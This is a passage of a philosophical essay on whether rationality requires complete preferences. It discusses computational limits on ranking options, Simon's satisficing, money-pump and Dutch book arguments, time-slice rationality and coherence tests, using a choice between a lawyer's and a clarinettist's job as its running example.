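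A checklist can include more subtle properties, such as whether a job's pay and meaning add up to more than 12. But the agent must first decide how much each is worth, which is what it couldn't do. Mandler and colleagues also point out that the shortest checklist may not be the easiest to use, because it may group options in ways that make little sense to the person choosing.

Other methods track what the agent cares about but take too long. *NP-hardness in preference elicitation* (MacIver, 2018) describes a choice that depends on a logic puzzle. The agent can take a sure reward, a larger reward only if a particular answer solves the puzzle, or a still larger one if the puzzle has any solution. Checking one answer is quick, but finding out whether any solution exists may take longer than the agent has. If the agent wants whichever option actually gives the largest reward, it may be unable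 to finish comparing the sure reward with the third option.

Some comparisons might never finish. Suppose an agent is comparing a sure prize worth 5 with a prize worth 10 if a certain computer program runs forever and nothing if it stops. If the agent runs the program to find out and the program never stops, the agent will wait forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

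The agent could instead estimate the chance that the program runs forever and rank the prizes by expected value. This would give it a complete ranking, so hard problems don't force an agent to leave gaps. But the ranking would be only as good as the estimate, and the agent may have little basis for choosing one figure over another. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes an agent that doesn't fully understand an option but can bound its value above and below by comparing it with simpler ones. If those bounds are 4 and 7, they leave the option unranked against a sure prize worth 5. A cautious agent could fill this gap by treating the option as worth 4, and a reckless one by treating it as worth 7.

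The comparison with a calculator supports less than it seems to. A real calculator shows an error when a number is too long for it, and we wouldn't say it is still disposed to give the right answer. Similarly, if an agent would die before finishing a comparison, it isn't clear that the agent is disposed to reach a ranking.

### Finding the best of many options

Even if an agent can easily rank any two options, it may be unable to find the best option in a large set. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, studies agents that make many choices at once, such as an investor deciding which assets to buy. With thirty assets to choose from, there are about a billion possible portfolios. If the investor is risk-averse and cares about total income, the value of one asset depends on which others are in the portfolio, so the investor can't consider each one separately.

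Camara calls a way of choosing tractable if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Some agents treat their choices as interchangeable, as an investor might treat income from different assets. Camara proves that maximising expected utility is tractable for such an agent only if its utility is a sum of separate utilities, one for each choice. For an investor who cares about total income, this means being risk-neutral. The result assumes that P ≠ NP, a widely believed but unproved conjecture, which implies that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast general method of solution.

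An agent with other goals could still choose quickly by maximising a simpler utility function, but this may serve its real goals badly. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara explains that for many goals, no fast method that fits expected utility theory can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible payoff, while some fast methods that break the theory's axioms can guarantee at least half. This result relies on a somewhat stronger assumption about which problems are hard.

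These findings show that an agent with limited time can do better by violating the axioms, but they don't show that it does better by having incomplete preferences. Camara's examples of successful methods include ones that violate continuity and ones that choose at random. The agent's difficulty is also in searching through many combinations, whereas completeness only requires it to rank any two options. An agent could therefore satisfy completeness and still have no practical way to find its favourite portfolio.

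### Simon and good enough options

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that a theory of rational choice should start from the information and computing power that people actually have. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he complained that the classical theory "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples". One of his examples is someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige, with no common measure for all four.

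Simon suggests that such a person set a minimum acceptable level for each feature and take the first option that meets every minimum, a procedure now called satisficing. An agent that wants at least 5 for both pay and meaning would reject C and L and take the teaching job, which scores 5.9 on both. It wouldn't need to decide how much pay is worth a given amount of meaning. It can raise its standards if acceptable jobs keep being easy to find, or lower them if it finds none.

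However, a satisficer may have complete preferences and lack only the time or information to find the best option. Simon also describes someone selling a house who regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. The seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but may have to accept or refuse the lower offer before knowing whether a higher one will come.

The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* raises the objection that setting the right standards may be as hard as finding the best option. Someone whose standards are too low will buy the first car on the lot. Simon answers that people can start with a rough standard and adjust it as offers come in. This avoids having to calculate the right standard, but it doesn't guarantee a good result.

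### When to stop thinking

Simon's seller stops searching when an offer is good enough. An agent can also stop comparing two options before ranking them, because the likely benefit of more thought may not justify the effort.

Suppose our agent believes that, with enough thought, it would settle on a weight for pay of either 0.3 or 0.7. At 0.3, C is worth 6.8 and L is worth 5.2. At 0.7, C is worth 5.2 and L is worth 6.8. The agent could spend another month thinking, which would give it a one-in-four chance of settling the question, but it would lose 0.3 points to missed earnings and worry. It can't say exactly how likely it is to settle on the higher weight, and accepts any probability from 0.3 to 0.7.

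| Chance of settling on 0.7 | Value of C now | Value of L now | Expected gain from a month's thought, if it would otherwise take C | The same, if it would otherwise take L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.32 | 5.68 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 5.68 | 6.32 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

For instance, if the chance is 0.7 and the agent takes C now, it has a 70% chance of taking the wrong job and losing 1.6 points. The expected loss is 1.12, so a one-in-four chance of avoiding it is worth 0.28. Every expected gain in the table is below 0.3, so the agent should stop thinking and take one of the jobs. It still has a preference gap between them, because C is worth more on some of the probabilities it accepts and L is worth more on others.

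Gustafsson could say that this agent has a preference it hasn't discovered. But it would probably still have no ranking after a month's thought, so it doesn't seem disposed to reach one in any ordinary sense. It might reach one after ten years, but few people would call it irrational for not waiting.

The statistician I. J. Good used the term "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility after accounting for the time and effort of deliberation. But working out how long to think also takes thought. Simon objected that people usually don't know how much time and effort further search would take or how to weigh the different features of their options. The agent in the example needed only rough estimates, but in other cases it might need precise ones.

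One response is to assess the agent's general method instead of each decision about how long to think. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian consider which program would do best on a given machine, taking into account the time it spends computing. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) likewise models an agent as choosing an algorithm, and reduces the agent's payoff according to the computation the algorithm uses. The best program for a limited machine may pick one of two options before it has ranked them. The agent can follow this policy without calculating that it is the best one.

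Bossaerts (2026), in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, reviews two decades of research and reports that people don't appear to decide in advance how much effort a hard choice deserves. This counts against the theory as a description of people, but it doesn't show that people would have to rank everything if they budgeted their effort better.

### Preferences as the result of reasoning

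If ranking options takes work, it seems odd to demand that an agent have a complete ranking before doing that work. Gilboa and colleagues expect completeness only once the reasoning is over. They write that, for someone making policy, "well-defined preferences are the goal, not the data".

They distinguish between accepting an axiom as a general rule about all of one's preferences and applying it to particular preferences to work out new ones. For example, if an adviser reminds a policymaker that she prefers one plan to a second and the second to a third, she can use transitivity to conclude that she should prefer the first to the third. Accepting Savage's axioms as general rules helps her less, because she learns that she should have an exact probability for the world warming by at least two degrees in five years, but not what that probability should be.

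Completeness is unusual because it gives an agent no way to work out the preferences it requires. An agent can use transitivity to derive a third preference from two others, but completeness requires only that the agent rank C and L in some way. An agent that reasons well from its existing preferences may therefore add many new ones and still have gaps.

### Who completeness might bind

One could accept that completeness is too demanding for people and still treat it as an ideal. Physicists often describe motion without friction first and add friction later, and some philosophers think we should likewise study rationality in agents without limits. Real people would then be more rational the closer they came to the ideal. Even Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which defends arguments for coherent preferences, accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation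 in complicated problems.

This works better for consistency than for completeness. Inconsistent beliefs must include at least one falsehood, so someone who removes an inconsistency has fixed a mistake. But someone who fills a gap in their preferences by ranking the options alphabetically is closer to completeness without obviously being more rational. Even an ideal agent might have gaps. With unlimited computing power, it could solve MacIver's logic puzzle, but it couldn't work out how much pay is worth a given amount of meaning if nothing determines this.

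A stronger claim is that no agent is rationally required to have complete preferences. The limits of finite minds can't establish this, because they would not excuse an agent without those limits. That claim needs a different argument, such as the one from conflicting values.

An intermediate view is that an agent must rank only the options it will actually face. This fits the way Gilboa and colleagues apply axioms to particular choices, which doesn't require an agent to compare every conceivable pair. It would also let Jane ignore the choice between singing and space travel. But someone who has to choose between law and music by Friday would still have to rank them. That choice involves only one pair, and the person may already have thought about it for months, so limited computing power is a weaker excuse for a gap there than for gaps that matter less in practice.

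Gustafsson can't accept this restriction, because his argument relies on the principle that preferences are irrational if they would lead to trouble in even one possible situation, however unlikely. Someone who restricts completeness to actual choices must therefore reject that principle or some other part of the money-pump argument.

### Whether "ought" implies "can"

The appeal to human limits assumes that people are required to do only what they can do. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* illustrates this principle with Beth, who sees Abe trapped under a ten-ton truck. She can't lift it, so it seems wrong to say that she ought to.

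But "can" is ambiguous when applied to ranking options. A person may be able to read any book in a library without being able to read all of them, and Gustafsson requires only that an agent be able to rank any pair it compares. In a sense, everyone can do this, since anyone can rank options alphabetically, but people often can't produce a ranking that reflects what they care about. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* makes a similar point about chess. An ordinary player is physically able to make a sequence of moves that would beat the grandmaster Anatoly Karpov, but can't beat him because they don't know how.

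Some philosophers deny that the principle holds for every kind of standard. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argue that a belief can best fit a person's evidence even if the person can't form it. The encyclopedia's example is a mother who can't bring herself to believe that her son is guilty, although the evidence shows that he is. A defender of completeness could say that an agent with incomplete preferences also falls short of a standard, even if nobody should blame it.

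The comparison is convincing when there is a right answer that the agent can't reach. MacIver's puzzle either has a solution or doesn't, so an agent that can't finish ranking the options is missing something definite, just as the mother is. The comparison is less convincing for law and music, unless one ranking of them is correct for the agent. If none is, more time and computing power would not help the agent meet the standard.

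## Whether exploitability can show that a preference is irrational

Suppose Gustafsson is right that an agent with a gap between the lawyer's job, L, and the clarinettist's job, C, will pay the recruiter a dollar at the start of the four-step pump. A dollar is a small loss, and few people will ever meet such a recruiter. Yet Gustafsson concludes that nobody can rationally have gaps in their preferences.

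### From a loss to irrational preferences

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, this conclusion rests on four claims:

1. In some possible situation, the agent knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free.
2. Doing so violates a requirement of rationality.
3. The agent's preferences forced the violation, because refusing to pay would have violated another requirement.
4. If preferences force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

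Gustafsson calls the fourth claim the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. It applies only when the agent is forced to break a rule. So it doesn't cover the simple pump, where the agent can swap L for C and then C for L− (the lawyer's job with a dollar less pay), because the agent could keep L and break no rule. In the four-step pump, the agent breaks the rule against paying for nothing if it accepts the first offer, and the precaution rule if it refuses.

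Gustafsson defends the principle by denying that there is "rational luck". He compares this to the debate about moral luck, in which Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel asked whether our moral judgements of people can depend on things outside their control. Twins might have the same preferences while only one of them meets the recruiter. If the gap were irrational only in that twin, the other would be rational only by luck.

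This does seem to show that the twins' preferences deserve the same verdict, but it could be that neither twin's are irrational. Whether someone *acts* rationally can depend on the situation even if the rationality of their preferences doesn't. Suppose a person makes two reasonable promises, and a freak flood then makes it impossible to keep both. They will have to break a promise, but the flood doesn't show that they were wrong to make both.

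Gustafsson could answer that the flood takes away the person's options, while the recruiter only adds to the agent's. The agent could still keep L for free, and it would if it had different preferences. But it would also keep L if it had the same preferences and followed Thornley's policy of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. So the comparison alone doesn't show that the preferences are at fault.

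The argument also depends on the second claim, because Preferential Invulnerability concerns violated requirements, not losses as such. If a mind-reader fined everyone who had complete preferences, those people would lose money without violating any requirement, so the principle would not imply that they were irrational. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that paying the recruiter is irrational and not merely expensive.

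### The parallel with Dutch books

For decades, philosophers have debated a similar inference about beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose someone is 60% confident that a new orchestra will survive and also 60% confident that it will fold. They regard 60p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the orchestra survives, and for another that pays £1 if it folds. If they buy both, they spend £1.20 and get back £1 either way.

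The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general theorem that if the prices a person treats as fair violate the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no set of bets from a restricted range guarantees a loss if the prices obey those laws.

Rabinowicz treats Dutch books and money pumps as arguments of one kind. Each is meant to show that someone who violates a constraint on beliefs or preferences can face a decision in which they will act to their own guaranteed disadvantage, even though the exploiter knows no more than they do. One can read this disadvantage either as the flaw in the person's attitudes or as a symptom of some other flaw in those attitudes.

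### The loss as a cost

An obvious objection to the practical reading, on which gaps in preferences are bad because they cost money, is that they hardly ever do. Suppose an agent has a one in ten thousand chance of meeting a recruiter who could extract $1,000 from it. Its expected loss is ten cents, and an afternoon spent trying to rank law against music is worth more than that. The agent could also refuse to deal with recruiters.

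Etchart, a critic of money pumps, suggested that competition between exploiters would drive down the price. Gustafsson replies that competition would reduce each exploiter's profit, but the victims would still lose their money. His reply is correct, but it doesn't show that exploiters are common.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a small sure loss can be better than the chance of a larger one, and a losing bet may bring some other benefit. The person could also make a sure gain. If a bookie bought the two orchestra tickets from the person instead of selling them, the person would collect £1.20 and pay out £1. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". If a possible sure loss counted against the person's beliefs, a possible sure gain would seem to count in their favour. Hájek avoids this result by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones.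 People whose beliefs obey the laws of probability can then make sure gains too, so such gains are no longer an advantage of violating those laws.

A deeper objection is that an attitude's bad consequences are the wrong kind of reason to call it irrational. If a tyrant fined everyone who believed that the Earth is round, people would have a reason to want to lose the belief, but no reason to think it false. Christensen (1996) similarly argues in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* that even if having degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability caused practical trouble, it wouldn't obviously follow that the beliefs themselves were defective.

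The objection is weaker for preferences. The point of a belief is to be accurate, and a fine has nothing to do with accuracy. But preferences are supposed to guide action, so it seems fair to criticise them for guiding it badly. The loss would have to come from the guidance itself, not from someone punishing the agent for having the preferences. The recruiter's dollar meets this condition, because the agent pays it after reasoning from its own preferences. This makes the dollar relevant, but a loss of that size could still be outweighed by the benefits of leaving the two careers unranked.

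Gustafsson doesn't rely on the practical reading. He writes that his argument against cyclic preferences is not meant to show that they are likely to have bad effects. He therefore thinks it avoids Derek Parfit's objection that such preferences may also have good effects, and John Halstead's objection that bad effects needn't be a sign of irrationality.

### The loss as a symptom

*Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) quotes David Lewis as saying that a person open to a Dutch book has contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. Lewis thought that worrying about meeting a bookie missed the point. The two orchestra tickets together are certain to pay £1, so they are worth £1, but the person values them at 60p each, or £1.20 in total. This conflict exists even if nobody ever offers the tickets.

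Philosophers dispute how well the argument from exploitability works for beliefs. Someone who doesn't know the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem may be less than certain that the theorem is true. This violates the laws of probability if they require certainty about all logical truths, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the person needn't have valued the same thing in two different ways. Also, bets that are acceptable individually aren't always acceptable together. A person who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to make both, because losing both would mean walking home.

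Christensen argues that the defect lies in the beliefs alone. Something would be wrong with a being that thought rain more likely than rain or snow, even if it had no preferences. For Christensen, a degree of belief "sanctions" certain odds as fair, meaning it justifies them, whether or not the person would ever bet. If we can work out, without knowing any facts about the world, that betting at those odds guarantees a loss, the beliefs that sanction them must be defective. The encyclopedia replies that beliefs sanction bets only in combination with preferences, so the loss can't show that the beliefs are defective on their own.

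Some guaranteed losses don't seem to reveal any defect. Suppose you are 30% confident of winning tomorrow's darts match, but you know that after a few drinks tonight you will be 80% confident. You sell a bookie a ticket now for 30p that pays £1 if you win. Tonight you buy it back for 80p, so you lose 50p whoever wins. You have violated Reflection, the principle that your confidence now should match the confidence you expect to have later, but your sober opinion is surely the sensible one.

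Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) compares a Dutch book of this kind with a pump against cyclic preferences. Both work only if the exploiter is persistent, and he uses the comparison to question whether exploitability must prove irrationality. Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2015) proposes a test for when it does, modelled on the definition of logical inconsistency. A person is incoherent only if they would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under *any* interpretation of the claims involved. The orchestra tickets meet this condition, since the person would still lose 20p if any other claim replaced "the orchestra survives". On Mahtani's test, the Dutch book argument for the laws of probability succeeds and the one for Reflection fails.

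### Whether a gap contains a conflict

Cyclic preferences are the easiest case for the diagnostic reading. If someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, then they prefer another option to whichever one they choose. Gustafsson argued in 2013 that this alone shows that the preferences are irrational, without appeal to trades or exploiters. Levy agrees that being open to exploitation would at most indicate a defect, not constitute one, but rejects even Gustafsson's simpler argument.

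Levy's reason is that preferences between pairs needn't settle what someone prefers when all three options are available. In an example of Broome's, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would seem cowardly. If he can choose any of the three, he may happily go to Rome. One could say that Maurice has no real cycle, since staying at home is a different option when the alternative is mountaineering. Levy answers that even someone with a real cycle could form a separate preference for the three-way choice, and so choose without dissatisfaction.

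An agent with gaps does not have the problem that makes cycles look irrational. If it chooses from C, L and L−, it can take C or L and prefer neither of the others to what it took. As long as its strict preferences are transitive, every finite set of options contains at least one option to which the agent prefers no other.

The two swaps of the simple pump would together contradict the agent's preference for L over L− if, as in Savage's theory, failing to prefer one option to another meant regarding the second as at least as preferred. But that assumption is completeness, which the argument was supposed to establish.

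A more promising diagnosis comes from Frank Ramsey, who first described Dutch books. He thought it absurd for a person's choice to depend on the precise form in which someone offers the options. An agent with gaps would never take L− if it could choose from C, L and L− all at once, but it might end up with L− when the offers come one after the other. Its preference for L over L− stays the same, but the options it can still get and how it chooses among them change. Under Thornley's policy, it would end up with C or L in both cases and still have the gap. So the dependence on how the options are offered could come from a bad way of choosing equally well as from the gap.

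### A choice, a sequence or the preferences

Gustafsson blames the first swap in the simple pump and the preferences in the four-step pump. But the agent's choices might also be irrational as a sequence even though no single choice is. Doody's *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (2019) opens with a case that suggests this. You pay a nickel to swap your banana for an apple, then another nickel to swap back. This looks foolish, but it isn't obvious that you broke any rule at either moment.

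The philosopher Brian Hedden denies that there are basic rules of this kind. On his view, which he calls time-slice rationality, every fundamental requirement of rationality concerns how your attitudes fit together at one time. Your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes matter only in the way your beliefs about other people's attitudes do.

Doody gives the main argument for this view. Rationality concerns what makes sense from an agent's own perspective, and what you did last week isn't part of your perspective today. Rational requirements should also be able to guide you. The advice "Buy the winning lottery ticket" would make you rich if you followed it, but it is useless because you can't tell which ticket will win. A rule that refers to the past can be useless for the same reason if you can't tell what happened.

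This argument leaves room for a version of Thornley's policy. Doody notes that "follow the plans you made yesterday" is a rule about conduct over time, while "follow the plans you now believe you made yesterday" refers only to your present state. One could restate Thornley's policy in the same way, as "don't take an option that you now believe is worse than one you turned down." That rule would guide the agent in the simple pump, who remembers giving up L. A time-slice theorist could still object that an earlier self's opportunities should count for no more than a stranger's, but that claim goes beyond the original argument.

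Doody also adapts a case that Hedden built around incomplete preferences. In the version with incomplete preferences restored, a contestant has a gap between a skiing holiday in box A and a beach holiday in box B. They put a $50 voucher in one of the boxes and then choose a box to take home. If they put the voucher in with the beach holiday and then take the skiing holiday, they miss out on $50 they could have had with the same holiday.

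The precaution rule doesn't help here, because the contestant runs the same risk wherever they put the voucher. If the sequence is irrational but neither choice is, Gustafsson's principle of rational decomposition implies that the contestant's preferences are irrational. That argument against gaps would be much shorter than the four-step pump. But a time-slice theorist would call the result unfortunate and deny that anything irrational happened.

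The theorist then has to explain why the contestant *seems* irrational. Doody contrasts the case with a second game show, in which the contestant doesn't know which holiday is in which box. The contestant puts the voucher in the box that is five times as likely to hold their favourite, learns that it holds the other holiday, and gives up the voucher to get the favourite. This contestant also misses out on $50 but doesn't seem foolish. Doody suggests that people have a deep-seated desire to tell flattering yet plausible stories about themselves. In the first show, the contestant could have kept up such a story by taking the box with the voucher. In the second, neither choice of box could have hidden that the contestant had lost the bet.

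An agent that stops at C in the simple pump looks as if it wanted music all along, while one that goes on to take L− has visibly wasted a dollar. Doody's hypothesis is speculative, but it offers a rival explanation of why such sequences seem irrational. Even on this account, the second swap could be a mistake for people who care about the stories they can tell, because it would leave them with a worse one.

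In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, Hedden uses "diachronic tragedy" for attitudes that lead a person, over time, to their own predictable disadvantage. He compares it to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. Both players can be rational and still end up with the worse result, so perhaps one person's successive selves can too.

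In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson replies that the prisoners fail because they want different things. The agent's successive selves have the same preferences, and the later ones know what the earlier ones did, so they should be able to coordinate. This is a good reply for agents whose preferences determine what they should do. But suppose two colleagues with the same gap in their preferences make job decisions for a client. The first swaps L for C, and the second swaps C for L−. They want the same things for the client, and the second knows what the first did, but their shared preferences don't determine which job either should pick.

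Gustafsson doesn't reject all requirements on sequences. The argument for precaution starts from the claim that the sequence of swaps is irrational, so he needs that claim. He also needs the past to be irrelevant once L is gone, since otherwise the second swap may be the mistake.

### Permitted losses and arguments that prove too much

One could try to shorten the argument by extending Preferential Invulnerability to preferences that merely *permit* a violation. The simple pump would then be enough to show that gaps are irrational. One might defend this extension by saying that preferences ought to guide an agent away from wasting money, and that an agent with gaps keeps its dollar only if it happens to pick the right option.

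But preferences aren't an agent's only protection against bad choices. *Money-Pump Arguments* acknowledges that further requirements could block a non-forcing pump without conflicting with the agent's preferences. A forcing pump is more damaging because such requirements can't block it without conflicting with those preferences, at least if the agent must also respect separability and precaution.

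Gustafsson himself uses an extra rule to protect ordinary preferences. Suppose someone who prefers more money to less faces an endless series of offers. Each offer adds a pound to their winnings, and they can stop at any point and keep what they have, so each offer looks worth accepting. But if they accept every offer, they must return all their winnings and pay an extra pound. If this loss showed that their preferences were irrational, money-pump arguments would prove too much, because preferring more money is not irrational.

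Gustafsson answers that the person can't be rationally required to accept every offer, because they would then foresee the loss and refuse the first one. To show that they aren't even permitted to accept every offer, he adds a rule against choosing an option that might rationally lead to something worse than anything the alternative could lead to. He therefore changes the rule for choosing and leaves the preferences alone, and a defender of gaps can ask to do the same. Gustafsson's rule depends only on what may still happen, while Thornley's policy also depends on what the agent has turned down, but this difference matters only if separability is true.

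Because the offers never end, the person could always have had at least a pound more by stopping later, so they can't avoid giving up a sure benefit. Gustafsson concludes that giving up a sure benefit can't always be irrational, but that it is irrational to let someone exploit you by paying for what you could have kept if you had refused every offer.

Gustafsson's case against gaps, however, needs more than a rule against exploitation. At the third step of the four-step pump, precaution requires the agent to take C, because otherwise it might later take C−, the clarinettist's job with a dollar less pay. If it took C−, it would get a worse version of something it could have had, but it would not be paying for something it could have kept by refusing every offer, because it never held C. Gustafsson covers this case with a separate, more general premise that it is irrational to pass up an option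 and then choose a soured version of it.

That premise applies only to pairs of choices, so it doesn't contradict what he says about the endless offers. There is also a natural reason to treat the endless offers differently from the four-step pump. With endless offers, every plan is worse than some other plan, so nobody can be at fault merely for following a plan that is worse than another. In the four-step pump, the agent can get C or L, and neither is worse than anything else on offer. One could therefore propose that agents must avoid any plan that is worse than an available plan which nothing beats. This would explain why paying the recruiter is irrational, and it would also imply that the contestant who leaves the voucher behind is irrational.

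### Why an avoidable loss would be irrational

The proposal still needs a defence. The philosopher Johanna Thoma distinguishes two standards for judging whether an agent serves its own ends. The first is that it should always aim for the best of what it can still get. The second is that it should do well by its preferences over what it could get at the start. Thoma argues that the first supports backward induction and the second supports judging whole plans, but that neither supports both. She is criticising an assumption stronger than Gustafsson's rule against exploitation, but the weaker rule also raises the question of whether one standard can support both it and backward induction.

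Gustafsson sees no reason why both standards shouldn't apply. They never conflict for agents who satisfy expected utility theory, and if other agents have to violate one of them, he says, that is what a money-pump argument is meant to show. But this assumes that the second standard is a requirement of rationality. A defender of gaps can accept only the first. By that standard, an agent that has lost the chance of L does nothing wrong by taking L−.

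Rabinowicz has suggested a different role for these arguments. People usually make decisions separately instead of planning them all together, and an agent that satisfies the usual constraints on beliefs and preferences can do this without exposing itself to a guaranteed loss. On this account, an avoidable loss matters because it shows that the agent's preferences make it unsafe to decide separately. This would give many agents a reason to fill the gaps in their preferences, since planning is hard work. But it would not show that gaps are irrational in an agent that can keep track of what it has turned down and choose accordingly.

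## Whether completeness belongs to coherence

A gap in an agent's preferences might be irrational even if it never makes the agent worse off. It is irrational to believe both that it is raining and that it isn't, because the two beliefs conflict. If a preference gap involves a similar conflict, defenders of completeness can argue from coherence without relying on money pumps.

### Structural and substantive rationality

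Someone who bets their life savings on a horse race may have beliefs and intentions that fit together perfectly, but they are ignoring strong reasons not to bet. Philosophers call this a failure of substantive rationality, which consists in responding well to reasons. A failure of structural rationality, or coherence, is a failure of attitudes to fit together. For example, a person might intend to buy groceries today and believe that this requires getting on their bike now, but have no intention of getting on the bike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives both examples and describes four typical features of structural requirements:

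- They concern combinations of attitudes.
- We can tell that someone violates them without deciding which of the attitudes is well supported.
- We can also tell this without knowing the person's situation or evidence.
- They apply whatever the attitudes are about.

The rule against cyclic preferences has all four features. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can see the problem without knowing what the options are. The encyclopedia's list of structural irrationalities includes cyclic preferences but not incomplete ones.

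Completeness has the last feature, since it covers every pair of options, but it fits the others less well. Jane, the electrician who has never compared singing with space travel, has a gap in her preferences. So does someone who can't say whether they would rather lose a fingernail or a hand. Jane's gap seems harmless and the other seems bizarre, and we can't explain the difference without mentioning the options and what each person knows about them. This suggests that when a gap is a fault, the fault is substantive.

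Some philosophers deny that substantive failures are failures of rationality. In *Reasons and rationality*, Broome imagines someone who ought to turn left but has strong, misleading evidence that they ought to turn right. No one would ordinarily call it rational for this person to turn left. If rationality is only coherence, as Broome thinks, and coherence does not require completeness, then no gap in a person's preferences is irrational in itself, however odd.

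### Testing the requirement

In *Rationality*, Broome offers two guides for identifying the requirements of rationality. A requirement must concern only the mind, so a person who stays in a burning hotel because they have no idea it is on fire isn't irrational. Satisfying it must also make the mind more coherent. Beyond this, Broome relies largely on intuition. Completeness concerns only the mind, but people disagree about whether a gap in preferences makes a mind less coherent. Broome's guides therefore leave people on each side with the intuitions they started with.

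The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that there are any requirements of coherence as such. On his view, people who respond correctly to their reasons will automatically be coherent. This suggests counting a combination of attitudes as incoherent if at least one of them must be unsupported, whatever the person's reasons are. By this test, cyclic preferences are incoherent if nothing can be better than itself and "better" is transitive. A gap in preferences is incoherent only if the person's reasons always require some ranking of every pair. Someone who thinks law and music are incomparable will deny this, and even someone who thinks one must be better, or the two equal, can accept that the evidence may not show which of these is true.

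In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip proposes a psychological test for incoherence. A set of attitudes is incoherent if having them partly consists in being disposed to give up at least one when fully aware of them all. His example is a philosopher planning a Saturday who prefers working on an article to volunteering, volunteering to watching television, and watching television to working on the article. The philosopher can keep these preferences while he considers the options two at a time. But if he announced all three together, he would seem to be joking or describing mere desires.

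Worsnip counts missing attitudes as well as attitudes, so the test also applies to gaps in preference. A person choosing between law and music may know that they prefer neither and aren't indifferent, and may stay that way for months. They may wish they could decide, but that doesn't cast doubt on how they describe themselves. A defender of completeness could insist that the person has a hidden or vague preference and is misdescribing it, but then there would be no gap for a requirement of completeness to forbid.

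### Adding and dropping attitudes

The tests favour opponents of completeness for a structural reason. *Abstract rationality* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of requirement. Consistency conditions forbid holding every attitude in a given set, completeness conditions require holding at least one, and "closedness" conditions require anyone who holds certain attitudes to hold a further one.

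| Requirement | Type | What violates it | Can the agent comply by only dropping preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclicity | consistency | preferring A to B, B to C and C to A | yes |
| Transitivity | closedness | preferring A to B and B to C, but not A to C | yes |
| Completeness | completeness | neither a preference nor indifference between A and B | no |

An agent with no preferences at all would satisfy acyclicity and transitivity, but it could satisfy completeness only by acquiring new attitudes. If incoherence is a clash between attitudes, removing enough of them should always end it. An agent can close a gap in its preferences only by adding attitudes, so incompleteness looks like a lack of attitudes rather than a clash between them.

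This argument is attractive, but it depends on how one states the axioms. Savage's theory can start from strict preference alone, with two rules. The agent must never prefer each of two options to the other. And if it prefers X to Z, it must, for any third option Y, prefer X to Y or Y to Z. In the jobs example, the agent prefers the better-paid lawyer's job, L+, to the original lawyer's job, L, but it doesn't prefer L+ to the clarinettist's job, C, or C to L. So it violates the second rule. It could comply by dropping its preference for L+ over L, and an agent with no preferences would comply with both rules. Yet if every absence of strict preference counts as indifference, any agent that follows both rules has complete preferences.

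The form of the axiom therefore can't settle whether completeness belongs to coherence. The answer also depends on whether the attitudes that Savage's rule forbids an agent to combine really clash. An agent can knowingly hold all of them, and ceasing to care about a raise would be a strange way to make its mind more orderly. The rule seems compelling mainly if one already assumes that having no preference between two jobs means being indifferent between them.

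Dietrich and colleagues also prove that an agent can't reason its way to completeness without risking its consistency, unless the completeness requirement is very weak. Following Broome, they treat reasoning as using rules to form new attitudes from existing ones. A rule that always produced a preference for C over L would fill that gap, but it would give contradictory preferences to an agent that already preferred L. In the same model, no agent can reason its way to consistency either, because this kind of reasoning only adds attitudes and inconsistent agents need to lose some. The result therefore doesn't show that completeness lies outside coherence. Dietrich and colleagues add that an agent could reason its way to completeness if reasoning could include choosing between several possible conclusions.

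### Opinions about everything

Few philosophers think that a rational person must have an opinion on every proposition. Most of us neither believe nor disbelieve that the number of trees in Norway is even. Philosophers even disagree about whether people must believe everything that follows from their beliefs, because doing so would clutter their minds with endless trivial consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some restrict the requirement to consequences a person attends to or cares about. If people may leave many questions open in their beliefs, why may they not do so in their preferences?

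Degrees of belief make the comparison closer. A person may think a claim neither certain nor impossible without being exactly 43% confident in it, and many philosophers represent such a person by a range of probabilities. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga argued that rational degrees of belief must be sharp, meaning that each is a single number. Elga considers two bets on a claim, which the agent receives one straight after the other and knows about in advance:

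- The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

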